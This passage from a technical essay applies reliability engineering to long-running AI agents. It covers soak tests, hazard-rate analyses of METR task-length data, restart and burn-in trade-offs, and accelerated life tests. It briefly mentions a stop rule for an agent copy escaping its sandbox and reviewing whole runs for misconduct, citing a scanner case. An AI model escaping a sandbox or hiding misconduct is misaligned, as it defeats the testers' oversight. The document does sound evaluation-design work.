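The fresh copies show whether a change comes from the agent's history. They get the original instructions and the current version of the shop's software, but none of the notes or earlier record. Langner and Andrzejak look for aging in a similar way, by comparing runs of different versions of the same program. For the agent, the comparison can come out in several ways:

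| Long-running copies | Fresh copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Get worse | Stay the same | Something in the accumulated record or notes does harm |
| Get worse | Get worse | A tool, the model service or the shop itself has changed |
| Get better | Stay the same | The agent has learned about the shop |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | No change large enough for the probes to detect |

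The probes for skill and for obedience to instructions need separate scores, since a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

Ten copies answering 20 probes each give 200 answers at each checkpoint. If the fresh copies pass 95% of the probes and the long-running ones pass 85%, the difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With one copy of each, the same percentages would mean 19 passes against 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The precision with ten copies is somewhat lower than it would be with 200 independent answers, because all the answers from one copy depend on the same history.

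The tester should check repairs on the shop's own pages, even if the agent's notes, summaries and final report all agree. Similarly, one of Microsoft's tests compares a device's clocks with an external clock, because the device's clocks can agree with each other and still be wrong. Someone also has to review each run as a whole, since checking one action at a time would miss misconduct like that in OpenAI's scanner case.

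The tester can use the logs to project slow changes past the end of the test, a calculation that nobody made for the Patriot. Suppose the agent's notes grow to 12,000 tokens in 48 hours, and the harness starts deleting old notes at 100,000. At that rate the deletions begin at hour 400, within the 500 hours that the company wants. Every copy passed, but the tester now knows that the test ended before any deletions could occur. Saved states also let the tester rerun a failure from the last checkpoint before it, preferably several times, since the agent may act differently each time.

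The tester should set the stopping rule before the test starts. If any copy of the agent gets out of its sandbox, the whole test stops. Otherwise it runs for the full 48 hours, even if the first day looks perfect, and copies that have failed stay in the count.

Suppose all ten copies finish, the readings are flat and the probe scores haven't moved. Ten successful runs are only enough to show, at 95% confidence, that at least 74% of such runs survive 48 hours. The copies have handled 800 error reports between them. If one report in a thousand has a format that confuses the agent, there is a 45% chance that none of the copies received one. The test would also miss a credential that expires after 14 days, unless the tester had put it on the list of known limits.

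## Estimating how an agent's failure rate changes with task length

The number of copies needed for a 48-hour test ranged from 302 to 6,338, depending on the Weibull shape that the tester had to assume. Engineers can take the shape for bearings from earlier measurements. This is harder for agents, because analysts have used METR's measurements of how success changes with task length, the best known of their kind, to argue for constant, falling and rising hazards.

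### How METR fits its curve

METR first measures how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks that take a skilled person from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a script. The researchers timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's "human time". They estimated the time for 21 tasks themselves.

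Each agent made about eight runs at every task, and each run counted as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted this curve for each agent:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and S(t) is the chance that the agent completes it. The time horizon h is the task length at which S is one half, and the slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, also gives horizons for other success rates. For example, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The company with the online shop wants a 95% success rate, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

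METR's curve looks like a survival curve but comes from a different kind of data. An engineer plotting the survival of fuel pumps follows each pump as it ages. METR's curve uses only the final result of each run, and each task has a single length, so the success rates at one hour and eight hours come from different tasks.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) read METR's curve of success rate against task length as a survival curve. He proposed the simplest kind, with a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 49% of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that a long task is a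 chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task, which would mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. A constant hazard did not fit the human results. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which predicts a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

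Ord withdrew his constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after an analysis by Gus Hamilton changed his mind. In January, Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Every model's shape parameter was below 1, which Ord took to mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

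Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The three curves then give these success rates:

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| 5 hours | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 1.9 minutes |

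With a falling hazard, the agent does better on very long tasks than Ord first thought and worse on short ones. The Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by only one or two percentage points between 1 and 20 hours, so choosing between them takes a lot of data. However, the fitted Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

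Hamilton's shape parameters clustered around 0.6 for both old and new models, while the scale parameter grew. This is consistent with the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), which points out that if the horizons for all success rates double together, the hazard must have halved at every point of the curve, whatever its shape.

The tester needs a shape that stays the same from model to model. With a shape of 0.6, 239 copies that all survive 48 hours would support the 500-hour claim, compared with 609 at a constant hazard. But METR's curve measures tasks by how long they take humans, while the company's claim is in running hours. A more basic problem is that the shape of the curve can come from differences between tasks.

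### How a pooled hazard can fall when no task's hazard does

Suppose an agent works on 500 easy tasks, each with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and 500 hard tasks, each with a constant hazard of 1 per hour.

| Hours worked | Easy tasks not yet failed | Hard tasks not yet failed | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 452 | 184 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 409 | 68 | 0.23 |
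| 3 | 370 | 25 | 0.16 |

The pooled hazard falls by more than two thirds in three hours because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, which leaves mainly easy ones. The agent doesn't get better at either kind.

The same thing happens in data like METR's if half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent then completes 64% of one-hour tasks and 40% of three-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard for all tasks would predict 26% at three hours. A Weibull curve through those two results has a shape parameter of 0.65, well within Hamilton's range. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also pointed out that the human curve might flatten for a similar reason, since it combines people of different abilities.

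Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. A log-logistic curve with a slope b of 1 or less can always come from tasks that each have a Weibull hazard with shape k, for any k that is at least b. If b is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the curve would be the same, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

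Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a hazard seem to fall, but not to rise. Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 therefore shows only that the shape parameter within tasks is at least 0.6. By Zhao's quick check, a METR curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard if its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon.

METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty, even at the same length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

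This variation also affects what an 80% horizon means. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) separates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty from the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task picked at random. Very hard tasks lower the second figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random task, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

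Moss first thought that METR's figure described an average task. METR replied that its fit includes every task of a given length, so the figure is closer to the random-task kind, and Moss agreed that the original description was wrong. The size of the gap is also in doubt. A statistician who works with METR applied the random-task definition and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

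Those estimates may be inaccurate. The statistician recalled hearing that, where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. He also thought that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the newer version of the task suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

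### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps because both runs face the same difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent completes 90% of the easy one-hour tasks and 37% of the hard ones. The chance of completing the same task twice is 82% for an easy one and 14% for a hard one, or 48% on average. The agent also completes 48% of two-hour tasks, because at a constant hazard one two-hour run carries the same total risk as two one-hour runs.

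If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first. The agent would then complete fewer than 48% of two-hour tasks, and the length that matched the success rate for pairs would be shorter than two hours. With a falling hazard it would be longer. Zhao turns this into a formula:

P(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

S(t) is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task of length t, P(t) is the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed, and k is the Weibull shape parameter within tasks. The task length at which S equals P(t) is twice t if k is 1, about 1.4 times t if k is 2, and four times t if k is 0.5. An analyst can therefore find k from the ratio of the task lengths at which the two curves reach the same value.

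Zhao applied this to the individual runs that METR has published, in an older release with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The leading models, meaning those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, number five in the older data and ten in the newer. The table shows how many had a 95% interval that indicates a rising hazard:

| Runs compared | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
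| Only pairs started in separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated human times | None possible | 0 of 6 |

For the five older models, the pairs from separate batches give shapes of about 2.3 to 4.1. Even a shape of 2 would require more than 26 times as many copies as Hamilton's shape of 0.6. No model in either release had an interval that indicated a falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

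The newer data are much less clear. Nearly every leading model seems to have a rising hazard when all tasks are analyzed together, but the result disappears when tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times are analyzed separately. This may be partly because smaller samples give wider intervals. Zhao suggests errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks as explanations but can't confirm either. The newer release is also not an independent check, because it shares 155 tasks with the older one.

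### Other explanations for a rising hazard

Repeated runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If a server problem makes all the runs in a batch fail, the extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. So Zhao also compared runs from separate batches, which he defined as groups that started at least an hour apart. This doesn't help if the same problem affects several batches.

The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which Zhao can't verify. To draw conclusions about the hazard during a run, he must also assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. He can't test this with METR's data either, because each task has only one length. Two-hour tasks may be more than twice as difficult for an agent as one-hour tasks. Zhao would then estimate a rising hazard even if the agent performed just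 as well at the end of a run as at the start.

Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt that difficulty rises evenly with human time. They modeled the relationship between the two with a curve instead of a straight line, and this better predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data on all 12 of their measures. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

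This flat stretch is more likely to reflect which tasks METR happened to include than agents almost ceasing to fail between two minutes and half an hour into a task. It also conflicts with Zhao's assumption that success follows a log-logistic curve, but Zhao still found a rising hazard for four of the five older models and nine of the ten newer ones after dropping all tasks shorter than 8 minutes.

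The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, programming and drafting, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The argument that one can't infer the direction of the hazard from METR's curve is sound, since it follows from well-known results in survival analysis and the small example above illustrates it. The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker, so a tester shouldn't treat a shape of 2 or 3 as a measured value.

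### Task length in *Beyond pass@1*

*Beyond pass@1* varied task length on purpose. Its authors, Khanal, Tao and Zhou, gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three repeats in each of two harnesses. That made 23,392 runs. With the basic harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes to 52.1% on those that take two hours or more:

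| Human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The paper concludes that success falls faster than a constant hazard per step would predict. For Qwen3 30B, it assumes that tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group need four times as many steps as the shortest ones. Given the model's 75.8% success rate on the shortest tasks, a constant hazard per step would give 33% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 22%. This result depends on the assumed number of steps. The longest tasks take humans at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant hazard per minute would reduce average success from 76.3% to well under 1%, far below the actual 52.1%. The same results therefore suggest that as tasks get longer, the hazard per step rises while the hazard per minute of human time falls.

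Human time is a particularly poor measure of task length for some kinds of work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25. From the shortest group of tasks to the longest, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

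Each length group also contains different tasks, so the results can't distinguish an agent's decline during a run from a difference in task difficulty. Difficulty seems to matter a lot. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the model finished even the first part of the task rose from 1% in the shortest group to 25% in the longest. The paper attributes this to errors that persist once a model has made them. But an agent that fails on the first part of a task hasn't worked for long, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start.

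The paper also tries to identify when a run goes wrong, which would provide a failure time within the run. It counts a "meltdown" when the entropy of an agent's last five tool calls reaches 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. DeepSeek V3 reached this threshold in 19% of runs on the longest tasks, typically around step 17, yet it was one of the best models on those tasks. An agent that reads a file, changes it, runs a test and looks something up would also reach the threshold, so testers can't treat the time of a meltdown as a failure time.

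The study is more useful as a warning against predicting performance on long tasks from performance on short ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same on the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but on the longest they scored 34.3% and 54.5%. A harness that let models keep notes didn't clearly help any of them on the longer tasks, and it made six of the ten worse.

### Measuring the shape for the shop's agent

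The tester can collect better data than METR's by repeating each scenario and recording how long every run lasts. Suppose the tester prepares 20 scenarios, each with its own version of the shop and its own stream of error reports, and runs five copies of the agent on each. The 100 copies run for up to 48 hours, which costs at most about $54,000 at the earlier price. If half of the scenarios have a constant hazard of 0.002 per hour and half have one of 0.02, the expected results are:

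| Scenarios | Copies that last 24 hours | Copies that last 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 91% |
| Hard | 62% | 38% |
| All | 79% | 65% |

Overall, 21% of the copies fail on the first day, and 18% of the remaining copies fail on the second. Again, the rate falls only because copies in hard scenarios fail sooner, not because the agent becomes more reliable.

To correct for this, the tester pairs copies from the same scenario and compares the share of pairs in which both copies last 24 hours with the share of single copies that last 48. If four out of five copies in a scenario last 24 hours, both copies last in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, or 60%. In the example, this share averages 65% over all scenarios, the same as the share of single copies that last 48 hours, so the hazard is constant within each scenario. If only 50% of the copies lasted 48 hours, the second day would be riskier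 than the first. This comparison doesn't need a Weibull or log-logistic curve, because the tester has observed the same scenario at both lengths.

With 100 copies, the 48-hour figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. A result of 50% would be clearly different from the expected 65%, but a result of 60% could be due to chance. The method also needs many failures, and an agent that just meets the company's target would, at a constant hazard, produce only about one in every two such tests. The tester needs scenarios hard enough to make many copies fail, but the way the failure rate changes over time in those scenarios may not apply to easier ones.

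Zhao's advice to use runs from separate batches is hard to apply here, because the tester doesn't have time for two 48-hour batches. If the model service has problems on the second day, they will affect every copy at once and the hazard will seem to rise. Fresh copies started at hour 24 can serve as a control, as in the soak test.

For work with a definite end, the tester can vary the size of the job. The agent might convert 10, 20, 40 or 80 of the shop's product pages to a new format, with the same first 10 pages in every version. The tester should repeat each version several times and score the pages in order. If errors increase only toward page 80, the agent is getting worse as it works. If it makes more mistakes on the first 10 pages when told that 70 more will follow, the size of the job affects its work from the start.

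Zhao also suggests planting errors in jobs like these. The tester could put a mistake into the agent's notes after page 10 in half of the runs, then check whether the agent corrects it, ignores it or repeats it on later pages.

The tester should mix short and long tasks in random order. In a trial run for *Beyond pass@1*, three models used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which made their success rates look up to 15% better. The tester should also record why each run stopped. The harness in that study ended a run if it used more than 120,000 input tokens or made the same tool call three times within six steps. Long tasks are more likely to reach a token limit, so counting every such stop as the agent's failure can make the hazard seem to rise.

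## Deciding whether to burn in, carry on or restart

If an agent's failures come mostly early, a company can supervise each run for a day or two and then rely on the runs that survive. If they come mostly late, it can restart the agent before they happen. Burn-in uses up the life of a product whose hazard rises over time. If the hazard falls instead, restarting the product brings back its early failures.

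### When burn-in pays

Burn-in is worthwhile if units differ, the weak ones fail early, and scrapping them permanently removes the weakness. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 chips, of which 5% have a defect that gives them a mean life of 100 hours, and the rest last 100,000 hours on average. If each chip's failure rate is constant over time, then after a week of burn-in (168 hours), exp(-168/100), or 19%, of the weak chips still work, along with 99.8% of the good ones.

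| Burn-in | Weak chips left | Good chips left | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| One week | 93 | 9,484 | 1.0% |
| Two weeks | 17 | 9,468 | 0.2% |
| Three weeks | 3 | 9,452 | 0.03% |

Without burn-in, 5.9% of the chips would fail in their first 1,000 hours with customers. After one week of burn-in, 2.0% would.

Each extra week of burn-in costs nearly as much as the one before but catches fewer weak chips. If burn-in costs a tenth of a cent per chip per hour, catching a weak chip costs about $4 in the first week, $21 in the second and $113 in the third. A factory that loses $50 on every early failure should therefore stop after two weeks.

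Burn-in wouldn't help if all the chips were alike. With a constant hazard, the survivors would be no better than new chips, and with a rising hazard they would be a week closer to wearing out. Screening also leaves the cause of the defect in place, so the next batch has to be screened too. Escobar and Meeker describe a shift in manufacturing from screening toward better design and production.

### How often products follow the bathtub curve

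In 1978 Nowlan and Heap sorted aircraft parts into six patterns, according to how the hazard changes with age. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* lists how common each pattern was. It calls the figures shares of failures, but they are shares of the items studied:

| Hazard over the life of the item | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then flat, then a steep rise (the bathtub curve) | 4% |
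| Flat or slowly rising, then a steep rise | 2% |
| Gradual rise throughout | 5% |
| Low at first, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| Constant | 14% |
| High at first, then flat or slowly rising | 68% |

Only 4% of the parts followed the whole bathtub curve, but 72% had a high failure rate when new. Wear-out was typical of simple parts, such as tires and brake pads. A complex part can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures rarely jump at a single age. Overhauling complex parts on a fixed schedule often raised their failure rate, because it brought back the high early rate.

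Hard drives behave differently. For *Disk failures in the real world* (2007), Schroeder and Gibson collected replacement records for about 100,000 drives. In the two data sets best suited to studying age, replacements rose year after year, and early failures were rare. One group of drives had no replacements in its first 12 months.

*Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (2025), from the cloud storage company Backblaze, found a flatter curve. Drives failed at about 1.3% a year when new and at a fairly even rate for most of their lives, with a peak of 4.25% at 10 years and 3 months. In the company's 2013 data, which came closest to a bathtub curve, the peak was 13.7% after little more than three years. Better drives may not explain all of the change, since Backblaze used consumer models in 2013 and now retires some drives while they still work.

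These records mostly begin after screening, so they don't show that burn-in is useless for drives. Schroeder and Gibson note that failures during manufacture or installation are probably missing from their data. Backblaze (2026) says that its software can't register a failure on a drive's first day, and that drives go through a qualification period before they enter the data center. Records of agents in production likely have a similar gap, because whoever set up an agent has probably already fixed the failures that appeared in the first few hours.

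Differences between drive models can matter more than age. Backblaze's drives overall failed at an annual rate of 1.24% in the first quarter of 2026. But two 24-terabyte models, both in service for less than a year on average, had rates of 2.9% and 0.4% since installation.

### What burn-in can mean for an agent

Copies of an agent run on the same weights, so no copy is weak from manufacture. Suppose a hundred copies get the same work and ten fail on the first day. If the company then starts all hundred again from a clean state, the ten that failed are as likely to succeed as the other ninety. What can differ is the configuration, the connections to tools, and the course of each run:

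| Source of weakness | What to test | How long the benefit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or harness | A few copies of each new configuration | Until the next update |
| Tool connections and credentials | Every installation | Until a connection changes |
| A bad start to a run | Every run | Until that run ends or restarts |

Testing a new configuration is a shakedown, a trial run to find faults that all copies share. If the prompt for the shop's agent contains two conflicting instructions, every copy has the fault. Running a few copies with varied error reports may well reveal it, and correcting the prompt once then helps all later copies.

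Tool connections are more like chips. If the company runs 40 shops, each with its own credentials, one wrong credential affects only one shop, so the tester has to check all 40. Unlike a factory with a weak chip, the company can replace the credential and keep the installation.

Runs differ because an agent may write a false note or choose a bad plan in the first hour and rely on it from then on. Suppose one run in ten starts this way and lasts 20 hours on average, while the others average 5,000 hours. About 81% of new runs would last 500 hours. Of the runs that survive 48 hours under supervision, 90% would last another 500 hours. Each new run has the same one-in-ten chance of a bad start, so the company must screen every run. If it restarts a run that has passed, it loses the benefit of the screening.

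Every change of model or prompt also calls for a new shakedown. A company that updates its agent every two weeks and runs a 48-hour shakedown each time spends a seventh of its time on shakedowns. It also never runs one configuration for the full 500 hours, because that would take nearly three weeks.

Updating all copies at once adds another risk. *Disk infant mortality in large storage systems* describes a "cohort effect", in which an operator replaces many drives at the same time and the new drives go through their early failures together. This could be worse with agents, because a fault in the new prompt would be in every copy. The company should update a few copies, complete the shakedown and only then update the rest.

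### How a restart changes the odds

Huang and colleagues proposed software rejuvenation, which means restarting a program before it fails, as a remedy for software aging. If engineers know of a limit on how long the program can run, they can restart it well before then, as airlines did with the Boeing 787. Otherwise, the best restart schedule depends on how the hazard changes with time.

Suppose a run of 500 hours survives with probability R, and the company splits it into m fresh runs of equal length. In the Weibull formula, a run one tenth as long has an exponent (1/10)^k times the original. Ten such runs together have 10 × (1/10)^k, or 10^(1-k), times the original exponent. For any m, the chance that all the runs survive is

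R_m = R^(m^(1-k))

If 40% of 500-hour runs fail, R is 0.6. The table shows the chance of at least one failure within the 500 hours. The last column includes a 2% chance that each handover between runs causes a failure, for example because the notes omit the rule about billing records.

| Fresh runs | Shape 0.7 | Shape 1 | Shape 1.5 | Shape 1.5, with handover failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 500 hours | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
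| 2 of 250 hours | 47% | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| 5 of 100 hours | 56% | 40% | 20% | 27% |
| 10 of 50 hours | 64% | 40% | 15% | 29% |
| 20 of 25 hours | 71% | 40% | 11% | 39% |

If the hazard falls over time (shape 0.7), each restart puts the agent back in its riskiest hours. If it rises (shape 1.5), splitting the work into ten fresh runs cuts failures from 40% to 15%, provided the handovers lose nothing. When 2% of handovers fail, five runs are better than ten, and twenty are hardly better than one. Ten runs lose their advantage over one when about 3.8% of handovers fail.

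Airlines face a similar trade-off with engines. In 1974, the engines on United Airlines' Boeing 737s became more likely to fail the longer they had run since their last shop visit. Engines left in service until they failed would have lasted 1,811 hours on average, or 0.55 failures per 1,000 hours. Removing every engine at 1,000 hours would have cut this rate to 0.37. But 69% of the engines would have arrived at the shop in working order, and total shop visits would have more than doubled.

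The formula assumes that a restart makes the agent as good as new. A restart clears the agent's record, but it doesn't undo any damage the agent did to the shop. If the agent has spent 200 hours patching the checkout page until nobody can follow the code, a fresh copy of the agent still has to work with that code.

The Weibull shape must also come from repeated runs of the same scenario. Pooled results can show a shape of 0.7 simply because some shops are harder than others, as with the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard within each shop is constant, ten fresh runs fail as often as one long run, so the predicted rise to 64% would be wrong.

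The published evidence doesn't support one rule for all agents. Zhao found no leading model with a clearly falling hazard, but the signs of a rising hazard depended on which tasks he included. In *EdgeBench*, one continuous run did better than several independent attempts, which suggests that a restart can lose useful experience. Anthropic's context resets helped one model but were useless for the next. The company therefore has to test its own configuration and retest it after an update.

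### Testing whether to restart

The most direct test is to take copies that are still working at hour 24, save their state and continue each one in three ways:

| Branch | Agent's record | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Kept | As the agent left it |
| Restart | Cleared, except for the handover notes | As the agent left it |
| New start | Empty, with no notes | Clean copy |

All three branches get the same error reports for the next 24 hours. If the restarted copies fail less often than those that carry on, the record did more harm than the handover. If they fail more often, either the record was useful or the notes left out something important, and the tester may be able to tell which from the logs. If both groups fail more often than the new starts, the cause may be damage to the shop, which a restart won't repair. This comparison includes any harm from the handovers, so the tester doesn't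 have to estimate it separately.

With 50 copies, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 40% and 15%. It takes 4,800 run-hours, or about $54,000 at the earlier price, plus the cost of any copies that fail on the first day. Detecting a difference between 20% and 10% would take about 200 copies. The copies that failed before hour 24 don't bias the result, because the company only has to decide about agents that are still running.

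This test covers only the second day. A restart that helps at hour 24 may do nothing at hour 400, or may be essential by then. The company can avoid part of this problem by restarting every 48 hours, so that no run lasts longer than the tester can observe. The 500 hours then consist of just over ten consecutive runs, each of which needs a 99.5% survival rate to meet the 95% target. To show this, the tester must run 609 copies without a failure, as in the earlier plan for a constant hazard. The tester no longer has to assume a constant hazard over 500 hours, at least for faults that a restart clears.

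The copies in this test must start with realistic notes and a shop that earlier runs have already changed. Otherwise the test covers only the first run. More frequent restarts would also let the tester observe some of the handovers. With a restart every four hours, a 48-hour test includes 11 handovers, compared with 124 in the full 500 hours. The test would still miss a false note that passes from run to run and does damage only after the fiftieth handover.

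## How accelerated life tests of physical products work, and how they mislead

Restarting an agent every 48 hours limits how far ahead the tester has to predict, but a company that wants one unbroken 500-hour run still needs a prediction for hours beyond those any test covers. Makers of physical products get such predictions from accelerated life tests. They pick the failure mechanism that matters, find a stress that drives it, and run units at several above-normal levels of that stress until enough of them fail. Then they fit a formula relating lifetime to stress and extrapolate down to normal use.

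### One test from start to finish

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic device that normally works at 10 °C. The maker had a target for the failure rate over the first 10,000 hours of use and over the first 30,000, which is nearly three and a half years. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that age such a device, so the engineers tested it at three higher temperatures as well as the normal one:

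| Temperature | Devices tested | Devices that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

The 30 devices at 10 °C would reveal little by themselves, because none failed. The hotter groups provide the failures, and the fitted law converts their lifetimes into lifetimes at 10 °C. It makes sense that the largest group ran at 40 °C. That is the closest of the three higher temperatures to normal use, but only one device in ten fails there, so it takes many devices to get a few failures. Meeker later listed testing equal numbers at every stress level as a pitfall.

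The third hot group also helps test the law itself. A straight line passes through any two points, so with only two temperatures the law would seem to fit even if it were wrong.

The analysis assumes that heat divides every device's life by the same number, the acceleration factor. If the factor is 10, a device that would have lasted 5,000 hours fails after 500, and one that would have lasted 50,000 fails after 5,000. In a Weibull distribution, the scale then shrinks while the shape stays the same. If the shape changes with the stress, early and late failures have different factors, and no single number converts test hours into hours of use. Metal fatigue is a common exception, because lifetimes typically scatter more at low stress than at high stress. Escobar and Meeker warn that an engineer who ignores this may overestimate life at low stress.

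### Laws for use rate, heat, voltage and temperature swings

Engineers have a different law for each kind of stress:

| Law | Stress | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Loads, copies or cycles per day | (test rate / normal rate)^p, usually with p = 1 |
| Arrhenius | Temperature | exp[E × 11,605 × (1/normal temperature - 1/test temperature)] |
| Inverse power | Voltage or pressure | (test stress / normal stress)^n |
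| Coffin-Manson | Size of temperature swings | (test swing / normal swing)^b |

Each law has a constant (p, E, n or b) that depends on the product and the failure mechanism, and finding that constant is most of the difficulty.

Use rate is the simplest. The factor of 14 for the washing machine bearing assumes that p is 1, meaning that the number of loads a bearing survives doesn't depend on how quickly they follow one another. This assumption often fails. A toaster has to cool down between slices, or the heat builds up and changes the result. Some parts of copying machines last for more copies when the machine prints faster. If the bearing behaved like those parts, with p at 0.8, the factor would be only 8.3, and a median of 10 months in the test would mean about 7 years at home instead of 12. Engineers can estimate p by testing at two or more rates.

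A faster test also leaves out idle time, which is another of Meeker's pitfalls. At eight one-hour loads a week, the machine is idle for the other 160 hours. A bearing that rusts between loads has 12 years to rust in a kitchen but less than one in the laboratory.

Heat makes a product age more in each hour of the test, without any extra use. Molecules react only if they have at least a certain energy, called the activation energy, and many more of them have it when the material is hot. Svante Arrhenius found the relationship between temperature and reaction rate by observation in the late 1800s. In the formula, E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), and the temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

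Suppose a chip normally runs at 55 °C and the test oven is at 125 °C. The part of the formula that depends on temperature comes to 11,605 × (1/328.15 - 1/398.15), or 6.22. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the factor is exp(0.7 × 6.22), about 78. Other activation energies give very different answers:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 hours in the oven stand for |
|---|---|---|
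| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 57 years |

A high activation energy means the reaction responds strongly to heat. An error of 0.1 eV nearly doubles the acceleration factor or cuts it almost in half, and errors of that size are normal. Escobar and Meeker describe an adhesive-bonded power element designed for use at 50 °C. Earlier experience suggested that its activation energy was between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor for a test at 120 °C could be anything from 13 to 46.

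Engineers can estimate the activation energy by comparing lifetimes at two test temperatures, but the extrapolation magnifies any error. Suppose the chip's maker tests at 105 °C and 125 °C. On the Arrhenius scale, the distance from 105 °C down to 55 °C is three times the distance between the two test temperatures. If the ratio of the two measured lifetimes is 20% too high, the predicted life at 55 °C is about 73% too long (1.2 cubed is about 1.73).

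For voltage, engineers mostly use the inverse power law. Escobar and Meeker report a test of generator insulation designed for 120 volts per millimeter. Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five levels, from 170 to 220 volts per millimeter, for 6,480 hours, or nine months. Every sample failed at the highest level and none at the lowest. The results gave an exponent of about 9, so going from 120 to 170 volts per millimeter shortens life by a factor of (170/120)^9, or 23. Nine months without a failure at 170 volts per millimeter would then correspond to 17 years in service. With an exponent of 7 it would be 8.5 years, and with 11 it would be 34.

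The inverse power law has weaker support than the Arrhenius law. Physical chemists can explain why reaction rates depend on temperature as they do. The power law is mainly a formula that has often fitted the data, although one can derive it by assuming that insulation loses strength in a particular way.

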